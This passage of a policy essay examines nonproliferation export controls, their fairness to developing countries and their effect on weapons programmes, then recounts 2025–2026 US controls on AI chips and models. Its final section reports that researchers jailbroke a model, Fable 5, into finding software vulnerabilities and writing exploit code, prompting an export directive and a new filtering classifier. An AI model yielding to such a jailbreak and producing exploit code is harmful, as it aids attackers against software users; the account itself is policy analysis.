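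Kazakhstan voted for all three, although it belongs to the NSG and has pledged to follow the Australia Group's guidelines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed it among the 27 co-sponsors in 2021, along with three other NSG members, China, Russia and Belarus. The UN General Assembly's record of the 2024 draft does not list Kazakhstan among the 28 sponsors. Its votes show that a government can want more cooperation on peaceful uses and still apply the controls, so suppliers should not treat every vote in favour as opposition to the groups.

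Neither list of sponsors includes India, Indonesia, Egypt or South Africa, which are among the Movement's largest members. Iran is also absent, though it has been one of the most persistent critics of export controls in the biological weapons talks. The sponsors included many smaller and poorer states that buy few of the controlled items, along with Pakistan, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which have long-running disputes with suppliers.

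China tabled a fourth resolution in 2026, and the First Committee approved it at the end of October. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the resolution urged states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations (Yicai, 2026). The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time, according to Xinhua (2026). The ministry said it had passed with a high vote but did not give the figures. The ministry also condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" and presented the resolution as a response to the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries as AI develops.

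China is poorly placed to lead this complaint, because as an NSG member it can block any change to the group's guidelines, and its own export control law is broader than most. That does not make the complaint wrong, but it may explain why some governments with the same complaint did not support the resolution.

### Treaty talks in 2025 and 2026

The treaty conferences have not settled the matter either. The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The 2010 action plan therefore remains the last text on nuclear exports that all members have agreed on.

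The BWC talks have been more concrete. In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, gave it until the end of 2026, and agreed in principle to set up a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. Iran and the Movement still support a Cooperation Committee, but most of the support has gone to a narrower plan from Canada and the Philippines, which are steering this part of the talks. Under this plan, a 20-member steering group would manage an assistance programme and a trust fund financed by voluntary contributions, and all parties could raise concerns once a year in a separate advisory group.

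The working group nearly agreed on this in December 2024 but could not reach consensus. Sharma reports that at the group's August 2025 session, the Movement said the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed how poorly the parties were carrying out Article X. Laos called access to scientific resources a "legal right" under the article. The next review conference is due in 2027.

The plan could bring benefits such as laboratory training and better disease surveillance to countries that need them, but it would not affect export licences. The models with the most support include no power to assess whether a party complies with Article X or to rule on a refused transfer. The suppliers resisted both powers in the 1990s.

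### Rules written by a minority

Critics are right that a minority of states writes the rules. The NSG acknowledges that non-members "have not been part of the decision-making process" and says it understands their concern. It argues that its members are only carrying out their own duties as suppliers, and that every state has the right to decide what it exports.

This defence is weaker because the guidelines also affect exports from countries that are not members. Other countries copy the lists, so a company in the Philippines or Singapore may need a licence because of a decision made at a meeting its government could not attend.

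Both groups have tried to answer the complaint by explaining their controls. After the 1995 NPT conference called for more openness, the NSG held public seminars in Vienna in 1997 and New York in 1999 and opened a website in 2002. It publishes each change to its guidelines, and its chair briefs governments and industry. At its fiftieth-anniversary meeting in Cape Town in 2025, it held a joint session for African governments that apply its guidelines or are considering doing so. Non-members can ask questions at these events and brief the group on their own controls.

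The Australia Group has a similar programme. It publishes its lists and the factors it considers before adding an item, which gives outsiders some idea of what may be added and a basis for comment. In 2014 it claimed to reach about fifty non-members a year. Between 2017 and 2019 it held regional meetings for Latin American, African and Middle Eastern states. These were its most open form of outreach, but Brockmann found no record of one since 2022, even as criticism of the group grew. The group has instead invited selected countries to sessions alongside its members' meetings, in Rome in 2023 and Berlin in 2024.

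Outreach helps a licensing official in Nairobi understand a new entry on a control list, but it does not let Kenya oppose the entry. The groups keep their discussions confidential, and Brockmann writes that the Australia Group has had to contend with being seen as a "secret, exclusive, cartel-like structure".

Some members of the Movement have joined the groups. South Africa and Belarus belong to the NSG, and India belongs to the Australia Group. All of the NSG's adherents except Israel are also in the Movement. Joining can change how a country sees the groups. MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, called the Australia Group an "indispensable mechanism" in *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025). The same institute published Sharma's article, which sympathises with the Global South's demands under Article X. Indian analysts can now hold both views, because India helps to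 write the controls and still wants more technology from richer countries.

But these members are too few to answer the charge, because only three of about 120 states have a vote in either group.

If the groups admitted every country, a government that wanted centrifuge parts for a secret programme could veto controls on those parts, because the groups decide by consensus. The groups could consult non-members more without giving them a veto. They could publish proposed list changes, as many governments do with draft regulations, and allow non-members a few months to comment before the members decide. A developing country's vaccine makers might then point out in time that a new threshold would cover an ordinary machine. Publishing most entries would give away no intelligence, because they describe industrial equipment in technical terms.

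### What refusal figures leave out

The NSG responds to the claim about trade by saying that its members normally cooperate and restrict trade only in exceptional cases. As evidence, it states, without giving figures, that members have refused exports to few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

The statement is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only listed items, so it leaves out refusals under catch-all controls. The part about programmes outside safeguards also follows largely from the NSG's own rules, which forbid most Trigger List sales to states with such programmes. That part shows that members apply the rule, but critics question whether the rule is fair.

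The European Commission and the US Bureau of Industry and Security publish licensing totals each year, and outright refusals make up a small share of them. This counts against the idea that suppliers routinely turn developing countries away. But the totals combine nuclear, chemical and biological items with encryption software, electronics and many other goods, and they include sales to rich countries. A test for discrimination would have to compare refusal rates for the same item and similar buyers in different countries.

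Even a detailed refusal rate would miss much of the possible harm, because it counts only applications that reach a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 laboratories in developing countries want to buy a listed fermenter in the same year:

| What happens | Laboratories | In the refusal rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters never quote a price | 20 | No |
| The buyer gives up on learning that the sale needs a licence | 10 | No |
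| The exporter withdraws the application, or officials return it undecided | 8 | No |
| Officials refuse a licence | 2 | Yes |
| Officials grant a licence | 60 | Yes |

The refusal rate here is 2 out of 62, or about 3 per cent, yet 40 of the 100 laboratories did not get the fermenter from these exporters. The rate also does not measure delays among the 60 approvals. One laboratory may have received its fermenter in a month, while another waited half a year and lost the grant meant to pay for it.

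But the figure of 40 would overstate the harm. Some of those laboratories might have bought a smaller fermenter that needs no licence, or ordered from a country outside the group. An exporter might have ignored others anyway because they could not pay. And if one of them was working for a weapons programme, the control was meant to prevent that sale.

Changes in the refusal rate over time can also mislead. When a government stops requiring licenses for harmless trade, as the United States did at the end of the Cold War, the remaining applications are the more difficult ones, so the refusal rate can rise even while the government blocks less trade.

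The critics' evidence is not much better. Sharma infers from developing countries' emphasis on Article X that they struggle to obtain biotechnology for peaceful research. They may well struggle, but conference speeches do not show how often or why. She also cites a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that Middle Eastern states had trouble with biosafety and biosecurity because they lacked funds. Easier licensing would not help a laboratory that cannot afford the equipment. States can fairly ask for such funding under Article X, but export controls did not cause the shortage.

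Sanctions further complicate the charge of discrimination. In the biological weapons talks, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often lead the criticism, and much of it concerns "unilateral coercive measures", their term for sanctions and embargoes, particularly American ones. They argue that these measures keep out medical and biological supplies and damage public health. If so, the harm could be serious, but most of it would continue even if the Australia Group disbanded. The distinction between sanctions and the Group's controls therefore matters when deciding which rules to change.

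Suppliers reply that they cooperate extensively and do not restrict legitimate transfers. There is little public evidence for this either. Since 2011 the BWC's parties have encouraged one another to report every two years on what they do under Article X. The preprint counts 39 reports, from 12 states, the European Union and a partnership of donor governments. These reports describe what donors chose to give. The convention's database also records what countries asked for, but only the parties can see those requests.

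Both sides therefore claim more than they can show. Controls certainly place some burden on legitimate buyers, since a Singaporean laboratory has to wait for an American licence that a German laboratory does not need. But nobody has shown whether the burden across developing countries is large or small. The groups are best placed to settle this because each already collects its members' licence refusals. They could publish yearly totals by region and type of item without naming a buyer or revealing a source.

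### Whether favoured states escape the standard

The NSG says it is committed to "maintaining the neutrality of export controls". Its 2008 exception for India is hard to reconcile with this, because it exempts one named state from a condition that still binds every other state outside the NPT. The critics are right about the NSG on this claim. But India is a developing country and a founder of the Movement, so this is not simply a case of rich countries favouring other rich countries. Pakistan, another developing country, has the most direct complaint about the exception.

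The claim fits the Australia Group less well, because the group has no fixed standard for buyers from which it could exempt a favoured state. But its members may ease licensing for destinations they trust, so two countries that meet every obligation under the BWC and the CWC can still face different rules when they order the same equipment.

The Non-Aligned Movement also wants suppliers to treat some countries differently. At NPT conferences it has supported full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply, and has called for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to Israel, which is outside the treaty. It holds that differences in treatment should depend on treaty status, which anyone can check, rather than on a supplier's opinion of a government. This standard is coherent and would have ruled out the exception for India. But it would also have required suppliers to keep selling to Iraq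 in the 1980s, when Iraq was a party to the NPT and had its declared nuclear material under safeguards, but was secretly working on a bomb.

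## Whether the controls slowed weapons programmes

The burden on legitimate buyers is easier to defend if the controls have kept weapons from governments that wanted them. There is some evidence that they have. However, much of the best evidence concerns American pressure on particular suppliers and buyers, and the effect of the two groups is hard to separate from the effect of that pressure.

### What the evidence can show

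A list of known cases probably makes the controls look less effective than they are, because cases where they failed leave inspection reports and court records. A government that tries to buy a reprocessing plant, finds no seller and drops the idea leaves little trace, and historians may later count it among the many governments that never wanted a bomb.

The effect of reforms is also hard to measure because members have mostly tightened the rules just after a weapons programme got past them. If few new programmes then appear, the new rules may be working, but the end of the Cold War or the spread of the NPT could also explain it. So could the threat of American sanctions, which academic studies have shown to help deter proliferation, according to CNAS (2019). Comparing countries is just as hard, because suppliers refuse the buyers they already suspect. The states with the most refusals will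 therefore often be the ones with weapons programmes, even if every refusal slowed a programme.

An export control can stop, delay or reveal a weapons programme. It can stop a programme only if the state can neither make an essential item nor buy it from another supplier. Otherwise, it may still delay the programme or make it more expensive. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argued that sanctions can cause such a delay, during which a leader may lose office, a military threat may fade or other governments may offer a deal. Refusing an export can have the same effect. A control can also reveal a programme when an official questions a suspicious order.

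### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s the London guidelines did not yet cover dual-use items, so officials had no shared grounds for questioning Iraq's orders for them and learned very little from the controls.

Western intelligence agencies also focused on reactors rather than uranium enrichment. Iraq turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981 and, according to Miller, acquired the technology largely without other governments' knowledge. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It thought Iraq's ability to build weapons by the 1990s would depend critically on whether a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor.

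Iraq was probably a few years from a crude nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began. The war and the dismantling that followed ended the programme, not suppliers' refusals to sell. The Trigger List may have delayed Iraq, since building equipment usually takes longer than buying it, but nobody can say by how much.

War on the Rocks counts the NSG's dual-use controls and the IAEA's Additional Protocol among the major updates to the non-proliferation system in the 1990s. They closed the gap that Iraq had used, but they came too late to be tested against Iraq's weapons programme.

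### Chemicals and equipment for Libya and Syria

The Australia Group already existed when Libya built its chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s. But the group's controls initially covered chemical weapons precursors, and it added manufacturing equipment only later. Western companies, chiefly Imhausen-Chemie of West Germany, could therefore help build the plant without supplying anything on the group's list.

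In 1988 the United States publicly accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which had been exposed by intelligence rather than a licence application. A German court jailed the head of Imhausen-Chemie, which had helped build the plant, in 1990. Germany also tightened its export law as part of a wider strengthening of controls after the affair.

Libya still made mustard gas. After it renounced its weapons in 2003, it declared about 25 tonnes, but no stockpile of nerve agents, which are harder to make. Tighter supply, sanctions, the publicity around Rabta and a shortage of skilled chemists may each have limited what Libya could make.

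The Belgian shipments to Syria contained isopropanol, which is on none of the Australia Group's lists. It is a common solvent that can also be used to make nerve agent. From 2013, EU sanctions required a licence to send it to Syria in high concentrations. Three Flemish companies shipped it there without licences between 2014 and 2016, and Belgian customs let the shipments leave. Isopropanol needed no such licence for most other destinations, which may be why the exporters and customs officers missed the rule.

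Customs later took the companies to court. The companies said they had not known about the requirement, but in February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted them of exporting without a licence and imposed fines and suspended prison terms. That offence did not require the court to decide whether the solvent had reached a weapons programme. The judgment gave other exporters a reason to check the rules for Syria, but it came years after the goods had arrived.

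### The Khan network and suppliers outside the groups

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network that supplied Pakistani centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between the late 1980s and 2003. It bought from companies in several NSG countries, but it also used trading firms in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were all outside the NSG, and the Emirates and Malaysia did not yet have comprehensive laws on dual-use exports.

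Intelligence services uncovered the network, as they had uncovered Rabta. In October 2003 western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes two months later. Resolution 1540 and the NSG's catch-all followed in 2004. The affair led two important trading centres, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, to pass export control laws that the NSG could not have imposed on them.

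In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) treats the network as evidence that the NSG worked. She argues that few buyers dared to deal with suppliers outside the group, and that Iran and North Korea could obtain sensitive technology only by doing so. The members' refusals did drive these buyers to a riskier source, but a determined buyer needs only one willing supplier. The North Korean example is also weaker than she suggests. According to Miller, IAEA analysis in 1992 concluded that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, using a reactor it had built in secret. Centrifuges from Pakistan gave it a second route to a weapon.

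Membership does not guarantee restraint. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) named Russia, China and North Korea as the most significant "secondary" suppliers of weapons technology, and Russia was an NSG member at the time. Ellis wrote that traditional non-proliferation tools had little effect on this trade, though in some cases they could slow a weapons programme, raise its cost or stigmatise it.

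### India after 1974

India got most of what it needed before the NSG existed. Gheorghe describes how India played suppliers off against one another in the 1950s, letting American officials know what the Soviet Union was offering and the British know that France was interested. Canada sold India a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, and India used American technology in its reprocessing plant. India separated its first plutonium in 1964. The Canadian reactor and the reprocessing technology were essential to the 1974 nuclear test.

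The suppliers that cut back their trade with India after its 1974 nuclear test could not take back the reactor it already had or the training of the people who ran it. India copied and adapted the Canadian power reactor design, made more of its own components and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

The restrictions probably harmed India's electricity supply more than its weapons programme. India's home-built reactors were small and slow to build, and by the 2000s the country was short of uranium to fuel them, which was one reason it wanted the 2008 exception. The weapons programme could continue because it needed far less uranium than a fleet of power stations.

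The controls delayed India's civilian industry and gave the country a strong incentive to replace imports. Any delay to its weapons programme is harder to judge, because India waited 24 years between nuclear tests partly for political reasons.

### Whether a state can build centrifuges alone

India was able to replace imported reactors, and another state might be able to make its own enrichment equipment. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states can now build basic gas centrifuges of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. A secret centrifuge programme is also extremely difficult to detect.

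Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he said that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as manufacturing tools improved. He concluded that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons, and reduce the threats those states face and the prestige the weapons bring.

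States and other groups pursuing nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes on their own, according to Carnegie's (2010) report of a discussion with the proliferation researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright. Other states, companies and illicit networks usually help them.

These two accounts are compatible, because Kemp is mainly concerned with what a state could do, while Kroenig and Albright describe what most have done. A state that could build a centrifuge in ten years may still prefer to buy the parts and have one in four years. Refusing to sell it the parts would then delay the programme by six years without stopping it. Kemp offers strong evidence that export controls cannot hold back a capable state indefinitely, but less evidence about whether they delay it.

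Kemp also allows for exceptions. He thinks political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya's programme, and possibly Iraq's, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Khan's network supplied centrifuge equipment to both Libya and Iran, for example, but only Iran built a working enrichment programme. An export refusal should therefore matter most to a state that cannot easily organise a substitute.

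In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins called Kemp's article well researched but doubted that it would settle whether to limit supply or reduce demand, a question that had divided American specialists since 1945. Governments can do both, and Kemp's finding matters most when they decide how much to spend on each.

### Whether civilian nuclear aid leads to weapons

Other researchers have examined exports that suppliers allowed. If civilian help makes nuclear weapons more likely, there is a stronger case for withholding it.

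*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that even apparently harmless civilian nuclear assistance, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann's related study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Four other researchers responded to *Spreading Temptation* in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

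Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek or obtain weapons. He counted a country as having a programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction.

| Measure | With a nuclear power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
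| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced US nonproliferation sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

In the first row, the probability is more than twice as high with a power programme, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a weapons programme easier with or without reactors. When Miller controlled for wealth and industry, a power programme raised the odds by about 40 per cent, an increase too small and uncertain to distinguish from chance. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

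Miller acknowledges that so few countries have started weapons programmes that his tests could miss a real effect. His results make a large effect unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann studied many kinds of cooperation agreements, and more than 20 countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Training and research could help a weapons programme even if power stations do not. This is a difficulty for export controls, because the knowledge a trained scientist takes home is harder to license than a reactor, and a supplier cannot withdraw it later.

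The row on intelligence matters for the third effect, revealing a programme. Nuclear power brings foreign contracts, inspectors and large buildings that other governments can watch. Miller's data come from 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries, which may not be typical of what American agencies believed. The agencies also overestimated weapons programmes more often in countries with nuclear power, in 48.1 per cent of assessments against 15.2 per cent for countries without it, so greater visibility brought more false alarms. Still, a supplier that refuses all nuclear trade with a country loses one of its best ways of seeing what that country is doing.

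Nuclear exports can also win political commitments. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) uses case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the NPT, and that joining meant they would face more serious consequences if they later tried to build weapons. A policy that cut civilian aid to the minimum would have removed that incentive to join, so a fall in exports is a poor measure of success.

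### Credit for supplier coordination

Gheorghe makes the strongest scholarly case for the NSG. She traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages. She then compared changes in this market with the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons.

By one researcher's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons in that last period. That is about one new nuclear state every four years before the group existed and one every thirteen years afterwards.

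The count depends partly on India. Gheorghe places it in the first period because of its 1974 test, but some other researchers date its nuclear status later. Moving India to the second period makes the slowdown smaller, from one new nuclear state every five years to one every ten.

The NPT had also come into force in 1970, and the two superpowers had begun to cooperate on many things besides exports. Gheorghe accepts that the treaty, the IAEA and the NSG worked together, but calls the NSG the key instrument. She models the group as a cartel in which any one member can block a sale. In practice, each exporting government makes its own licensing decisions, as China's reactor sales to Pakistan show, so at least some of the credit should go to the powerful states that pressured other suppliers.

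South Korea began seeking the means to build a bomb in 1969, when the United States was reducing its military presence abroad. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, and American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw from the sale in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and to stop funding the reactors it had already sold there.

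South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Gheorghe says the NSG adopted its guidelines that same month, so they can hardly have caused the change. The London talks had already started and probably made it easier to get France and Canada to cooperate. But the threats that moved South Korea were largely American, and Miller says the country also feared losing American military protection and aid.

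Taiwan, too, relied on nuclear fuel that the United States controlled. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the island's nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, according to a study that Miller cites. They expected nuclear power to provide half of the island's electricity in the near future. Sweden had become dependent more gradually. In the early 1960s its nuclear officials concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium made more financial sense than a design better suited to weapons, and the American fuel came with inspections.

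The United States had influence over Taiwan and Sweden because it was already selling them something they needed. Under a complete embargo, it would have had much less to threaten them with.

### Which programmes the controls hindered most

The controls seem to have hindered nuclear programmes most when a state needed a large, specialised plant, only a few countries could sell it, and the state depended on those countries for other things. South Korea and Taiwan met all three conditions. Reprocessing plants suit this kind of control because they are hard to hide and few companies build them. Such controls should work less well against small centrifuge plants, as Kemp argues.

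States with money but few capable engineers, such as Libya, come next. Libya could hardly do without foreign supply, so tighter controls could delay its programme by years, but Khan's network showed that a single outside supplier could undo much of the controls' effect. The controls did least against states that could train their own specialists and were prepared to wait, such as India after 1974, and these were often the states whose weapons worried suppliers most.

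The statistical studies above cover only nuclear weapons, and their findings do not transfer easily to the Australia Group. Chemical and biological programmes use smaller plants and more common materials, and many more companies can supply them, so a refusal by one group of countries is less likely to stop them. The group's controls could still make a programme slower and more expensive, and an unusual order could reveal it. Suppliers acted too late in the cases of Rabta and the Belgian shipments, but the public record would not include any buyer who gave up after a first refusal.

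## Country-based controls on AI in 2025 and 2026

A government can restrict AI by licensing the chips that train and run models, the rental of computing power, the export of model weights, or the use of models over the internet. The United States tried all four in 2025 and 2026, and it sorted recipients differently each time. Chips fit existing export law about as well as fermenters do, because both are physical goods, but lawyers still dispute whether that law covers rented computing power or online use.

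### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. For chips, it then relaxed the requirement by country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025):

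- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual authorisation.
- Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap.
- For the most sensitive countries, officials would presume denial.

The top tier was much narrower than the Australia Group. It left out India, Mexico, Türkiye and 17 of the EU's 27 members, all of which belong to the group. The caps were also new, since neither the Australia Group nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group limits how much a country may buy in total.

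The rule allowed some exceptions to the caps. A buyer could receive chips equivalent to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s each year without a licence. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere except arms-embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere, such as Brazil or Kenya.

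The control on weights did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*: nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then American companies, partners and allies were protesting about its effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, when it removed the country tiers and the control on weights. The most ambitious attempt so far to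 classify every country for AI controls therefore never took full effect.

### Easier chip sales to China and the Emirates

The decision not to enforce the rule left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. One, from November 2023, required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when they operated elsewhere. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that this requirement applied to such companies worldwide (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). It is unclear how many chips had gone to Chinese firms abroad in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

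BIS had meanwhile made some sales to China itself easier. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, after an announcement by President Trump in December 2025. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The first condition protects American industry and has no direct connection with weapons.

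The United Arab Emirates gained more in July, when BIS moved it out of two columns of Country Group D, which covers states of concern, and into the favoured group A:5. BIS also let the Emirati government and certain companies receive advanced chips and servers without a licence. It cited the country's military partnership with the United States as a reason, including Emirati support for an American operation, and noted that the Emirates had reaffirmed its promises to invest in American data centres. It also credited the Emirates with a commitment to prevent diversion, the only one of these reasons that would count under the Australia Group's guidelines.

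### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice BIS uses to tell one exporter that a particular transfer needs a licence. The department did not publish the letter at the time, but journalists obtained the wording. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide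 or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the exporting country. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office could use the models. American export law does not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so Anthropic could not have identified who was covered by checking passports alone.

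The ban treated all foreign countries alike. A British hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory, and citizens of America's closest allies got no exemption. The ban's scope named no adversary states, but Lutnick did when he explained it. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

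Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

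### What prompted the directive

Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the government's security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It later confirmed that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

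Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are correct, foreigners could get elsewhere almost everything that the directive stopped them from getting through this jailbreak. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

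The government has explained its reasons briefly. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

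Other parts of the story are known only second-hand. Kessler would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Another report suggested that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

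Hoefer distinguishes two tests the government might have applied. The government could ask whether a model gives an adversary something not already available, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test. The second is easier for officials to apply and lets them act before an ability has spread, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. Because Lutnick made the decision privately, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell which test he had used.

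### Whether online use is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The other was a rule that lets BIS inform an exporter of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

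Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But that rule concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. A narrower letter covering users in the countries the rule names would have been easier to defend in law, though Anthropic would still have needed a way to identify those users.

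A more basic problem was that using a model remotely might not count as an export. Customers of a model like Fable 5 send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that are typically in the United States. In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as not being an export if the code or technology behind it was not transferred. All three were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown took as a sign that legislators thought new authority was necessary.

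Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised these doubts with Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 act, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

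### Partial exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Foreign nationals' access now depended on their employer. Without a licence, a French engineer at an American power company could use Mythos 5 only if the company was on the government's list. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version made for the general public, remained under the original ban.

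OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this arrangement but had not issued a directive, and OpenAI called it a short-term step.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to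 extend Mythos 5 access to its wider group of partners, including those abroad.

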